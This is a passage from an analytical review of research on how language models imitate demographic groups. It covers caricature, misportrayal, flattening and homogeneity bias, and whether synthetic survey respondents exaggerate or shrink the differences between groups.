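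The comparison is also slightly biased against the models, because their prompts stated a race while the survey only asked people to describe themselves. People who had just read "You are a Black woman" might also mention race more often. This could explain some of the racial vocabulary, but probably not the references to kimchi.

### The missing human reference

CoMPosT uses no human sample, so it may flag a faithful imitation as a caricature. If a group's members really do discuss a topic differently, such an imitation will move away from the default and towards the group. For a Black person commenting on the removal of historic statues, the persona words on GPT-4's axis included "racism", "race" and "experiences". Black Americans may well mention racism more than other people do when discussing statues, and a model that reproduced this difference accurately would score above zero.

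Cheng, Piccardi and Yang anticipate part of this objection. Opinions on some topics differ greatly between groups, they point out, so a persona may properly influence the output, and individuation alone is not caricature. They are right that the classifier can't detect caricature by itself, but the exaggeration score has the same limitation. A score of zero represents what the model writes for an unspecified person, and no point on the scale represents what the group's members write. A model that scores 0.5 has exaggerated nothing if real comments by the group would also score 0.5 on the same axis, but a great deal if they would score 0.1.

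The researchers worked without a human sample because comparing a model with existing studies tests it only on questions that people have already answered, and the model may have memorised the results. Most of those studies also used multiple-choice questions, which don't help judge free text. These are good reasons to have a quick warning test, but its warnings still need to be checked against comments written by real members of the group.

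The objection matters more for some topics than for others. Few people would expect most nonbinary guitarists to bring gender into a discussion of sheet music, so the result for that topic is convincing without a human sample. But being 80, Black or nonbinary can affect a person's health and how doctors treat them. Some of what the method counted as caricature on health, the topic with the highest score, may therefore have been relevant to the subject.

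The marked-words method has the same weakness when researchers compare only one set of model texts with another. In the survey by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, words about maths and anime distinguished the Asian participants from the White ones. Many readers would have called those words a stereotype if a model's Asian persona had used them. The survey had only 26 Asian participants, so a few enthusiasts could have produced the result, and it is weak evidence about Asian Americans in general. It still shows why a word that sounds like a stereotype does not prove exaggeration.

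For survey answers, *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) expresses the differences between simulated countries as a percentage of those between real ones, so 100 percent is a match. To test this measure, the researchers moved every country in real survey data 50 percent farther from the overall average. The measure rose to between 231 and 254 percent, since it grows roughly with the square of the gap. A standard measure of error rose by at most 3.9 percent of the error that a typical model makes, so a model could exaggerate the differences between countries by half and lose very little on an ordinary accuracy score.

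## Sameness within groups and the outsider's view of them

A model could reproduce the average difference between two groups exactly and still misrepresent both groups. One possible error is flattening, or too little variation within a group. For example, the model might give every nonbinary person almost the same opinion, when real nonbinary people disagree with one another. Another is misportrayal, which means the output is closer to how outsiders imitate a group than to how its members speak for themselves. Researchers need answers from many members of the group to detect flattening, and they also need imitations by outsiders to detect misportrayal.

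Angelina Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, collected both. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States for 16 identities, with 100 members and 100 outsiders for each. The identities were:

- Black, White and Asian people
- women, men and nonbinary people
- Black women, Black men, White women and White men
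- Baby Boomers, Millennials and Generation Z
- people with ADD or ADHD, people with impaired vision, and people with no disability

In July and August 2023, the researchers asked the same questions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, a chat model whose makers had removed moralising responses from its training examples. The persona prompt was "Speak from the perspective of [identity] living in America", and each model gave 100 free-text answers per question.

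From 15 earlier papers, the researchers drew four reasons for naming an identity in a prompt, and they wrote questions for each.

| Reason for naming an identity | Questions |
|---|---|
| Only members can answer from experience | What it is like to be a member of the group in America today |
| Identity is relevant to the answer | Two political topics per group, such as immigration or healthcare |
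| The task is subjective | Whether three messages are offensive (race), or how to reword complaints positively (gender) |
| The researcher wants varied ideas | Three tasks, such as listing the harms of an app for renting other people's personalities |

### Whose view the models gave

To test for misportrayal, Angelina Wang and colleagues compared each model's answers with the members' answers and with the outsiders' imitations. They first deleted phrases that named the identity, so that two answers would not look alike just because both began "As a woman". They then used six measures of distance. Two count shared words and word pairs, two compare embeddings, and two compare ratings on a five-point scale, such as how hard an answer makes the group's life sound. For each model answer, one of the embedding measures finds the closest member answer and the closest outsider answer. If the outsider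 answers are reliably closer, the comparison counts as misportrayal.

Applying six measures to four models gives 24 comparisons per group for each question. When asked what it is like to belong to the group, the models were significantly closer to outsiders in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. On the two political questions combined, this was true in 32 of 48 comparisons for nonbinary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The subjective tasks showed no such effect, probably because naming an identity barely changed the answers.

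An answer from GPT-4 shows what misportrayal can look like. The question was about immigration policy, but the model, speaking as a person with impaired vision, explained that it could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border. Sighted people may imagine that blindness affects a person's views in this way.

These counts are weaker evidence than they seem. The 24 comparisons reuse the same 200 human answers and several of the measures overlap, so 16 out of 24 is much weaker evidence than 16 independent confirmations would be. The researchers also found that members and outsiders often did not differ significantly. The difference between them was clearer for Black people and Black women, who are not among the five groups with the strongest signs of misportrayal. When members and outsiders give similar answers, it matters little which of them a model is slightly closer to, as the researchers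 partly acknowledge.

Two of the measures can also confuse misportrayal with a difference in variety. They average the distance from a model's answer to every human answer, and this average grows when the human answers are spread out. For squared distances, the relation is exact:

average squared distance = (distance to the group's centre)² + variance of the group's answers

Suppose the squared distance from a model's answer to the centre of the members' answers is 1, and the variance of the members' answers is 4. The average squared distance from the model's answer to each member's answer is the sum of these, 5. If the squared distance to the outsiders' centre is 2 and their variance is 2, the average is 4. The model would count as closer to the outsiders even though its answer is nearer to the typical member's view. This could happen whenever outsiders' imitations of a group vary less than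 the members' own answers.

Some participants also seem to have used a chatbot. One of the researchers read the answers for four groups and judged that a language model had probably written 8 of the 100 imitations of women but none of the women's own answers. For nonbinary people, it had probably written 6 of the imitations and 2 of the members' answers. The researchers kept these texts because they found no reliable way to filter them out. Even a few could greatly affect the measures that look for the nearest human answer, since different chatbots are likely to produce similar texts. The bias would run the other way for men, for whom 5 of the members' answers and none of the imitations were suspect.

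A model's ratings can also be closer to outsiders' than to members' because the model exaggerates. Outsiders tended to rate life as harder for racial groups than members did, and the models rated it harder still. If members average 3.0 on the five-point scale, outsiders 3.5 and a model 4.5, the model's rating is closer to the outsiders' but does not match it. GPT-4 inflated the difficulty more for White men and White women than for Black men and Black women, which may help explain why White people had the highest count.

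The study gives fairly good evidence that the 2023 models often failed to imitate nonbinary people and people with impaired vision accurately, but weaker evidence that they had picked up outsiders' views of these groups in particular.

More recent work on disability shows a different error. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compared disabled people's self-introductions on Reddit with 360 posts each from GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B, written as people with autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy, depression or an unspecified disability. The models often idealised disabled people's lives and left out the distress that was common in the real posts. They also disproportionately associated topics such as careers and entertainment with people whose disability status the prompt did not mention.

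This resembles what disability scholars call "inspiration porn", portrayals of disabled people that exist to inspire everyone else. But Bombieri and colleagues did not ask non-disabled people to imitate disabled people, so they could not test whether the models were repeating an outsider's view. People may also be more likely to write about their disability on Reddit when they are struggling, so the real posts may be gloomier than the lives of disabled people in general. The models in the 2023 study made life sound too hard for racial groups, while these models made it sound too easy for disabled people. The tasks may explain part of the contrast, because answers about life in American society tend to mention hardship and social media introductions tend to be cheerful.

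### A narrow range of answers

The evidence for flattening is much more consistent. Angelina Wang and colleagues measured the variety of each set of 100 answers in four ways: the share of unusual words and phrases, the average distance between two answers, their total variance, and how many points of the five-point scale they covered. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure, for every kind of question and almost every group. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points in 100 answers.

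When imitating nonbinary people, the models repeatedly mentioned how hard it is when others ignore one's pronouns. The real participants' answers varied more. One wrote, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns", and another discussed disputes over who counts as nonbinary. If any participants used chatbots, this probably made the human answers more alike, so the true difference in variety may be slightly larger.

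The comparison is between 100 different people and one prompt run 100 times. The people differed in age, politics and upbringing, none of which the prompt mentioned. A perfect simulator would fill in these details differently on each run and so match the variation among the people, but an actual model may need to be given them. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) tested this on twelve usability studies, in which people look at a screen and click where they would start a task. The prompts gave the models either individual profiles matched to the original participants or a description of the whole population, but the simulated participants still varied less than the real ones.

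### The argument from training text

Angelina Wang and colleagues argue that both problems follow from how developers train language models, so newer models trained in the same way will have them too. Their argument has three premises:

1. Online text rarely records who wrote it, so a model seldom learns which words came from members of a group.
2. When a text does name a group, it is often about the group, and an outsider is at least as likely to have written it as a member.
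3. Training rewards a model for predicting likely text, which discourages it from giving a wide range of answers.

The first two premises are meant to explain misportrayal. If the phrase "a person with impaired vision" appears mostly in what sighted people write, a model prompted with that phrase will write the way sighted people do. The third premise is meant to explain flattening.

Both premises about authorship are plausible, but the researchers did not count how often members and outsiders write the texts that name each group. Self-identified members wrote some of these texts, including the introductions that Bombieri and colleagues collected and posts on forums such as r/ADHD. The argument therefore depends on the proportions written by members and by outsiders, which probably differ from group to group.

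Angelina Wang and colleagues suggest that misportrayal is worse for groups that outsiders mention more than members do. They argue that white people seldom mention their own race, while outsiders often discuss nonbinary people and people with impaired vision. This explanation fits the results, but it gives a different reason for each group. American writers also often mention that someone is Black, yet Black people were not among the groups with the clearest misportrayal. A proper test would count member and outsider authors for all 16 identities and check whether the counts predict the results.

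The researchers did test one prediction, that a name would lead a model to text by a group's members more reliably than a label, because writers' names often appear beside their work. They replaced the labels for Black and White men and women with names such as Darnell Pierre, Imani Pierre, Jake Cook and Molly Cook. For Black men and women, the names often brought the models' answers closer to the members' own, but a gap remained, and there were exceptions, such as Llama 2's answers for Black men. The names helped less for White men and women.

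This partly supports the premises, but the prompts with names also used different instructions. They said "You are [name]. Speak exactly like you are [name]", while the prompts with labels asked for a perspective. When the researchers tried both wordings with the label "Black woman", GPT-3.5 gave noticeably different answers and Llama 2 slightly different ones. Part of the improvement in those two models may therefore come from the wording. Names also don't help with nonbinary people or people with impaired vision, because a name does not reveal either identity.

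Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, provide evidence that models can come closer to group members' own answers without new training data. They asked whether simulated Democrats and Republicans see their own party and the other one as real partisans do. This is a demanding test because partisans often misjudge each other, and an answer that sounds right to an outsider may be wrong for a member. Earlier methods, including lists of demographic labels, did poorly at reproducing the differences between partisans' views of the two parties. The researchers instead used invented life stories, written as interviews and averaging 2,500 tokens, which brought the distribution of answers up to 87 percent closer to the human one. Because the stories contain far more information than a label, this gain does not show that labels make models draw on text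 written by outsiders.

### Does training reward the commonest answer?

The premise about likelihood is the weakest of the three. During pre-training, developers minimise a quantity called cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ p × ln(q)

Here p is how often each continuation really occurs, q is the probability the model gives it, and the sum runs over all continuations. Suppose 60 percent of people give answer A, 30 percent give B and 10 percent give C. A model that assigns these probabilities has a loss of 0.90. A model that gives A 98 percent and the others 1 percent each has a loss of 1.85. The loss is lowest when q equals p, so the training objective penalises flattening. The researchers drew answers at random, which avoids the flattening that would occur if the model always gave its most likely answer.

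Something else must therefore reduce the variety. A model that has seen few examples of a group may rely on general patterns, and text about a group may be repetitive. Later training is another likely cause. Kang and colleagues argue that training on human preferences reduces a model's varied answers to one cautious, professional voice. In their experiments, base models showed a wider range of tone, moral judgment and political opinion.

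Angelina Wang and colleagues also suspect that this kind of training made the GPT models' answers especially uniform. Wizard Vicuna was trained without moralising examples and its answers still varied less than people's, so a cautious style cannot be the only cause. But all four models had some form of chat training, so the study could not separate the effects of pre-training from those of later training. The researchers' prediction that newer models will have the same problem rests more on the observed pattern than on the argument about likelihood.

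### Higher temperature

One way to get more varied answers is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. It changes the probability of each possible next token as follows:

new probability = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and T is the temperature. At T = 1, the probabilities stay as they are. If three tokens have probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent, a temperature of 1.4 changes them to about 60, 25 and 15 percent.

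Angelina Wang and colleagues tried temperatures of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 with GPT-4 answering as Black and White men and women. GPT-4 used as many unusual words and phrases as people did only at 1.4, when its answers broke down into nonsense. Even then, the answers varied less than human ones on the other three measures. Wizard Vicuna became incoherent at 1.8, with the same result.

A likely reason, based on the formula, is that a higher temperature makes every unlikely token more likely, including nonsensical ones. In the example above, a nonsensical token's probability would rise from 0.1 percent to nearly 0.6 percent. In a 100-token answer, the chance of at least one such token would grow from about 10 percent to over 40 percent. The temperature setting does not specify a different opinion for each answer, so the wording varies much more than the views.

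### Variety without naming an identity

Some people put identities in prompts just to get a wider range of ideas. Angelina Wang and colleagues object that this essentialises identity, treating race, gender or disability as a fixed trait that determines how a person thinks. GPT-4's openings included "Hey girl!" and "Hey sis" when it responded as a Black woman, and "Hey buddy" when it responded as a White man.

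To find out whether the demographic identities were needed, the researchers compared them with other prompts on the three tasks that called for varied ideas. These prompts included political leanings, Myers-Briggs personality types, star signs, and short random biographies, such as that of someone with a cat named George. Every model produced at least as many distinct ideas with one of these alternatives as with any demographic identity. The random biographies usually did best, although one of the three measures overstated their advantage because the models repeated details from them. Prompts with no persona generally did worst.

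This is a strong argument against naming identities in prompts for brainstorming, where any source of variety will do. It does not apply when someone wants to know what a particular group thinks, because adding star signs to a prompt produces varied ideas but no information about real people. The researchers accept that people from different groups may notice different harms in a product, and they judge prompts meant to capture those differences by the stricter standard of whether the answers match human ones.

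### Whether models make some groups more alike than others

A model may make every group seem more uniform than it is, and do this to some groups more than others. Psychologists have found that people tend to see socially subordinate groups as more alike than dominant ones. Lee, Montgomery and Lai tested GPT-3.5 for the same tendency, which they call homogeneity bias, in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (2024). The model wrote 52,000 texts of about 30 words each, including stories, biographies and social media profiles, about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. The researchers measured how similar the embeddings were for every pair of texts written from the same prompt.

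Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations, texts about Asian Americans by 0.31, and texts about Hispanic Americans by 0.18. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.037 standard deviations. If the similarities follow bell curves, a random pair of texts about African Americans is more alike than a random pair about White Americans about six times in ten, and a random pair about women is more alike than a random pair about men only slightly more than half the time.

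Lee and colleagues also found the racial difference with all six other similarity measures they tried. The gender difference was less stable, and among Asian and White Americans its direction depended on which program produced the embeddings. The reported certainty is too high for both differences, because the analysis treated almost 13 million pairs as independent observations although they came from 52,000 texts.

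Shared subject matter explains part of the racial difference, because GPT-3.5 wrote about hardship more often when the character was not White. But the difference remained when the researchers analyzed texts about hardship and the other texts separately. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the training data may contain fewer examples of these groups, or more stereotyped ones.

Later work has looked for the cause of the bias. *Homogeneity Bias as Differential Sampling Uncertainty in Language Models* (2025) tested the idea that models choose tokens with more certainty when they write about Black Americans and women. Of the models tested, only GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.2 showed this pattern. In *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4*, Lee (2025) varied the temperature and a related setting, and the bias persisted. However, small changes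 to a prompt's wording can change the bias considerably.

All of these studies depend on embeddings, and recent work on sameness in general has examined whether such measures can be trusted. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) criticises an influential 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that different models give very similar answers. The 2025 study judged similarity only by comparison with pairs of answers to different prompts. By that standard, almost any two answers to the same prompt would look alike, whether people or models wrote them.

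*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) uses human answers as the reference instead. Across 23 models and 13 languages, the average similarity was 0.857 for the models' answers and 0.657 for people's. The models' answers were more alike in every language. This was also true with two other embedding programs and with a measure that counts only shared strings of four characters, so the difference is unlikely to be a product of one measure.

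Comparing two groups is harder, because the differences are smaller and the measure has to rank similar sets of texts correctly. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) used two embedding programs to judge whether a chat model's ten answers to a question all had essentially the same meaning. At one threshold, the programs found that they did for 78 and 92 percent of 50 questions, so both rated the answers as very uniform. But the number of distinct meanings one program found for a question was almost unrelated to the number the other found (a correlation of 0.033). The correlation may be low partly because the answers to most questions had only one meaning by either count, which left little variation to compare. Still, the result suggests that two programs can agree that a model's answers are alike but disagree about which questions get the most similar answers.

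The racial difference in GPT-3.5 does better on this test than the gender difference, because its direction was the same with every embedding program. But Lee and colleagues compared the model's portrayals of the groups only with each other, not with texts by real people, whose descriptions of themselves may also vary more in some groups than in others. Asking members of all eight groups to write the same kinds of 30-word text would show how much of the difference the model had added.

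## Opinions attributed to groups in simulated surveys

Survey answers are easier to compare than free text, because people and models choose from the same options, but studies of them still disagree. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave a language model short backstories based on the demographic details of real survey participants, and its answers reproduced broad patterns in American political surveys. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) reports that Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found synthetic averages that could come close to the survey's, but answers that varied too little. The links between people's characteristics and their answers also often differed from the real ones, and some ran in the opposite direction.

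*Missing the Margins* (2025), a review of this research, found that studies reached opposing conclusions even when they examined the same populations with similar techniques and models. In 2026, researchers came to disagree mainly about the size of the differences between groups.

### Groups that look too far apart

Chen and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on two large surveys. The General Social Survey (GSS) measures Americans' attitudes, and the wave of the World Values Survey (WVS) they used covered 63 countries. In each prompt, they listed one real respondent's details and asked how that person would answer, "based only on this profile". The GSS profiles gave age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. The WVS profiles gave age group, sex, education, country and type of settlement, but nothing about politics.

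One GSS question asks whether everyone is better off if the man achieves outside the home and the woman takes care of the home and family. Political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in people's answers but 60 to 69 percent in the models' answers. Many real conservatives and liberals depart from their side's typical view, but few simulated ones do. This question and the one about confidence in banks are extreme cases, since the models' figure on the GSS was typically higher than people's by about 10 percentage points or less.

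Companies use synthetic respondents partly to choose which segment of the public to target, so Chen and colleagues worked out what a marketing or policy team would conclude from the simulations. For each question, they calculated the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale, then took the gap between the highest and lowest shares. When Sonnet gave single answers, its median gap was 2.3 times the human gap on the GSS and 2.5 times on the WVS. Across the four models, the medians ranged from 1.3 to 4.1 times the human gap on the GSS and from 2.0 to 4.7 times on the WVS.

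A team that relied on Sonnet would also often target the wrong group, because the model misidentified the group with the strongest attitude in at least half of the comparisons on each survey. In 28 percent of the WVS comparisons, the team would have found a large division between groups that differ little. For example, the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13 to 24 percent across seven political categories, but a bank that trusted the simulation would plan for sharply divided customers.

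Small samples, which inflate η², probably inflate these figures too. Each of the seven political categories has only about 14 simulated respondents per question. Suppose a model gave every respondent a 50 percent chance of the high answer, whatever their politics. The highest of the seven groups would still exceed the lowest by about 36 percentage points on average, by chance alone. Chance could also make the wrong group have the highest share. The problem is smaller when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer, or when the comparison has only two large groups, such as men and women.

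Chen and colleagues calculate confidence intervals for the model gaps by resampling the same respondents, so the intervals do not remove the upward bias. The largest gaps are still hard to attribute to chance. For example, the 74-point gap between education levels on whether government should provide for people has an interval from 60 to 86 points. The typical two- to fourfold increase is less certain and may be an overestimate.

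Using a more capable model did not reduce the exaggeration. When the models gave probabilities, group membership explained about 10 percentage points too much of the variation for Sonnet on both surveys, and about 6 points too much for the smaller Haiku. A trivial change to the prompt, reversing the order of the answer options, also changed about 10 percent of both Claude models' GSS predictions, whereas repeating the same prompt changed only 1 to 3 percent.

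Pew's September 2026 study found exaggeration with much richer prompts, which gave a model each panel member's profile and earlier answers to create a "digital twin" of that person. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, report that the twins were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. This finding about accuracy does not by itself show whether the twins exaggerated or understated how these groups differ from others.

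### Opinions that fit together too neatly

If a model relies on party to answer every question, it also exaggerates how closely a person's opinions on different subjects are related. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gave three models profiles that included party and ideology. The models made the gap between Democrats and Republicans too wide, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers as in people's. Their answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's answers.

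The wide party gap could produce the extra correlation. Suppose two equally large parties differ in the same direction on two issues, and nothing else connects a person's answers. The correlation between the issues is then 0.05 if party explains 5 percent of the variation on each issue, and 0.5 if it explains 50 percent.

Political scientists call this connection between opinions "constraint". Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared it in 28 models and in the 2024 GSS, using 52 questions about attitudes. One of their measures is the share of all variation that the first principal component explains. This component is the single weighted score that captures as much of the variation as possible. If every pair of the 52 answers has the same correlation r, the share is:

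share = (1 + 51r) / 52

A correlation of 0.1 gives a share of 12 percent, and a correlation of 0.3 gives 31 percent. A high share means that one score, such as a position on a left-right scale, predicts much of what a person thinks. Barrie and Cerina conclude that synthetic personas distort this structure.

The distortion matters even if a model gets every overall percentage right. Suppose half the public supports each of two policies. If the two opinions are unrelated, 25 percent of people support both. If the model's simulated answers have a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 37.5 percent, and a campaign looking for people who support both policies would expect 50 percent more of them than there are.

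Of the three models in *Latent-Predisposition Personas*, GPT-6.1 Sol had the most extreme results on every statistic. It also answered all the questions for a persona in a single call, so its earlier answers were in context and may have made its later ones more consistent. The result is therefore poor evidence that stronger models exaggerate more.

### Groups that look too much alike

Aspen Wang, Shan and Ku found the opposite problem. They gave models up to 15 details from a respondent's record and the same person's answers to eight other questions. The first survey was a 2019 Pew questionnaire on economic inequality, with 1,000 respondents and 63 target questions. The second was the American part of the 2023 International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), on national identity, with 1,513 respondents and 27 target questions. Eleven open models answered both surveys, and three commercial models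 answered only the Pew one.

The median model shrank the typical difference between groups to about a fifth of its real size and missed 55 percent of real differences. For three in ten real differences, the model's answers would have led a researcher to conclude that the groups differed by less than 5 points. A regression fitted to other respondents' answers missed only 19 percent of real differences. The regression had the advantage of learning from human answers to the same question, but its success shows that the profiles and earlier answers contained enough information to recover most of the differences.

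In the Pew survey, Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to say that they did not want the federal government to prioritise reducing economic inequality. Seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other, even though the prompt stated the person's race. On another question, Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government has no responsibility to provide adequate income in retirement. In seven models' simulated answers, atheists said this more often than Catholics. Overall, about one in nine of the clear differences between groups in the models' answers were in the opposite direction from those in the survey.

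The models did much better on people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, than on their attitudes. The table shows how many real differences in the Pew survey the median model and the regression each reproduced.

| Differences between groups | Median model | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances, all 474 | 76% | 92% |
| Attitudes, all 807 | 22% | 77% |
| Circumstances, 20 points or more | 92% | 99% |
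| Attitudes, 20 points or more | 34% | 94% |

The regression also predicts attitudes somewhat less well than circumstances, but that explains little of the models' shortfall, especially for the large differences. Aspen Wang, Shan and Ku suggest that the models preserve differences in circumstances because these follow closely from income, age and education, which the prompt states, while attitudes vary widely within every group. They describe the split between attitudes and circumstances as exploratory. They divided the questions by wording before computing these figures, but the idea came from their earlier comparisons by race.

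The models reproduced differences by religion and ethnic origin least well. The median model kept 0.63 of the size of religious differences in circumstances but none of the religious differences in attitudes. In the ISSP, it kept 0.01 of the size of differences by ethnic origin, and the models reversed almost half of the ethnic differences they clearly showed. In six models, for example, simulated people of English origin were more likely than those of Mexican origin to say that a true American needs American ancestry, whereas real respondents showed the opposite pattern. In the Pew survey, differences by household income reached 0.71 of their size among real respondents.

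Results also varied widely between models, so the figure of one fifth is a poor guide to the best current ones. In the Pew survey, the median ratio ran from 0.01 for Qwen2.5 7B to 0.85 for Gemma 4 31B, with GPT-4.1 at 0.53 and GPT-6.1 Terra at 0.64. None of the models had a typical difference as large as the human one. In all five families that the researchers ran at two sizes, the larger model reproduced more of the Pew differences, by 6 to 18 points.

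### Whether answers follow the label or the person

Even when a synthetic survey reproduces a real difference between groups, the model may have learned little from the individuals it stands in for. It may be label-following, meaning that the group differences come from the label in the prompt more than from the person described. Aspen Wang, Shan and Ku tested this by separating the two:

1. They kept each respondent's eight earlier answers but replaced the profile with that of a randomly chosen respondent.
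2. They had the model answer the target question from this mixed prompt.
3. They sorted the answers by the profile in the prompt and measured the differences between groups.
4. They sorted the same answers by the respondents' real attributes and measured the differences again.

Sorting the model's answers by the group label in the prompt shows the differences caused by the label, while sorting them by people's real attributes shows those caused by each person's earlier answers, the only part of the prompt that still comes from the real person.

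People with household incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. In the median model, the difference between these income groups was 51 points when simulated respondents were grouped by the income stated in their prompts, but 2 points when they were grouped by the real respondents' incomes.

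Sorting the answers by the prompt's profile reproduced 36 percent of the real differences overall in the Pew survey and 25 percent in the ISSP. Sorting by real attributes reproduced 12 percent in each. To check that the sorting itself did not create differences, the researchers applied the same random labels to answers from prompts with no profile, and only about 1 percent of the differences appeared.

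Following a label can be reasonable, since the prompt presents the swapped profile as true, and a person asked to guess whether someone owns shares would also look at the stated income. The regression also followed the swapped labels, but it still reproduced 27 percent of the Pew differences and 15 percent of the ISSP ones when the researchers sorted its predictions by real attributes. The earlier answers therefore contained information that the models didn't use, though not much in the ISSP.

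The result weakens a common check on synthetic surveys, which is whether they reproduce known differences. A model can pass much of this check using labels alone. That may be good enough for estimating how many high earners own shares, but it is not evidence that each synthetic respondent answers as a particular real person would.

Most of the differences between groups in the models' answers came from the group label, but the typical difference was still far too small. Evidence that answers depend on a label therefore does not show that the label exaggerates those differences.

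### Different topics, different errors

Ratto's comparison covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values, and whether the models exaggerated or missed differences between groups depended on the topic. The models rarely reproduced which groups differed most. On some questions they erased differences in access to services and other lived experience, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity. They were also less accurate for disadvantaged groups: people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and racial and ethnic minorities.

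The erasure of differences in access to services does not fit neatly with the idea that models preserve differences in circumstances and lose differences in attitudes, because access is also a circumstance. The explanation may be that knowing a person's income makes it easy to guess whether they have savings, but helps much less in guessing whether they could get a service when they needed it. Neither study tested this explanation.

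*Population Fidelity* (2026) supports Ratto's finding that the survey average was more accurate than the models' group answers. It compared models with a baseline that gives every demographic group the same central answer, and the baseline was at least as accurate in 157 of 164 tests. On the study's scales, the models' median score was 0.83 for accuracy but only 0.06 for the pattern of differences between groups. In 30 tests, agreement with the real pattern was zero or very slightly negative. The study interprets this as models missing the differences rather than systematically reversing them, but a figure near zero could also result from correct and reversed differences cancelling out.

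Simulated differences can still be useful when a researcher already has a real overall result. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) rates an estimate by the number of real group members a pollster would have to interview to do equally well. For the views of party supporters in recent polls, using the overall result as the estimate was as accurate as interviewing 11 supporters. Adding the model's predicted difference between the party and the public to the overall result was more accurate. With GPT and Claude models, this method was equivalent to 14 to 65 interviews when the model estimated the party and public figures in separate calls, and to more when it estimated them together.

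This method works around one of the problems in Ratto's comparison. Suppose 50 percent of the public and 60 percent of a party's supporters back a policy, and a model predicts 70 and 82 percent. The model's figure for the party is 22 points too high, so it is a worse estimate than the public's real 50 percent, which is 10 points too low. But adding the model's 12-point difference to the real 50 percent gives 62 percent, which is only 2 points too high. This helps because subtracting one prediction from the other removes any error they share. The method should work less well for groups whose differences the model reverses or compresses to almost nothing.

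The direction of a difference between groups may also be easier to predict than its size. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) registered a model's predictions before collecting the human answers, so the model could not have memorised them. For three of the four group divisions tested, the simulated respondents predicted which questions would separate the groups and in which direction. A survey designer could use such predictions to choose promising questions, then ask people those questions to measure the differences.

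### Why the results conflict

Chen and colleagues studied the same broad question as Aspen Wang, Shan and Ku, but the two teams differed in almost every choice that could affect the answer.

| | Chen and colleagues | Aspen Wang, Shan and Ku |
|---|---|---|
| Typical gap, relative to people's | 1.3 to 4.7 times, depending on model and survey | 0.21 times in the median model |
| Details in the prompt | Demographics, with politics and party on the GSS | Demographics without politics or party, plus eight earlier answers |
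| Answer format | One answer, or stated probabilities | Probabilities of the answer options |
| Models | Two Claude and two Llama models | Eleven open and three commercial models |
| Groups | Include political views, country, education and sex | Include income, religion, ethnic origin and education |
| Gap measured | Highest group minus lowest | Every pair of groups |
| Differences tested | All, including those near zero | At least 5 points among people, and unlikely to be chance |

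The choice of measure alone cannot resolve the conflict, because flattening could explain a high η² but not the wide gaps that Chen and colleagues also found.

The choice of models cannot fully explain the disagreement either, because both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B. Chen and colleagues found that every model they tested widened the typical gap, but in the other study the same Llama model shrank it to 0.27 of its human size in the Pew survey and 0.06 in the ISSP. The questions, prompts or calculations must therefore matter too.

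Aspen Wang, Shan and Ku tested whether differences went missing because the eight earlier answers in their prompts drew the models' attention away from the profile. They also ran seven of the models on prompts with a profile but no earlier answers. These models reproduced 40 percent of the Pew differences and 34 percent of the ISSP ones, almost the same as with eight answers. The earlier answers are therefore unlikely to be the main reason the models missed so many differences.

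Chen and colleagues partly tested another explanation, the answer format. On the WVS, asking for probabilities instead of single answers reduced the median excess for Llama 70B from 0.14 to 0.05. It made almost no difference for Sonnet, and it did not help either Claude model on the GSS. So single answers contribute to over-determination in some models but do not account for all of it. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* supports this conclusion, because the party gap was still too wide when each answer was drawn at random from the model's probabilities, which should not widen a gap on average.

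Answer format does affect accuracy more generally. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes an experiment by Prolific, a company that recruits people for research. Asking each persona for probabilities instead of one forced answer cut the error in the overall distribution of answers by 35 to 48 percent. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang read predictions from a model's internal activity instead of its answers. This improved the match with people's answers by 52 to 66 percent across 22 demographic groups. Both results show that a model's answers can poorly reflect what it has learned about opinions, though they don't show what happens to the gaps between groups.

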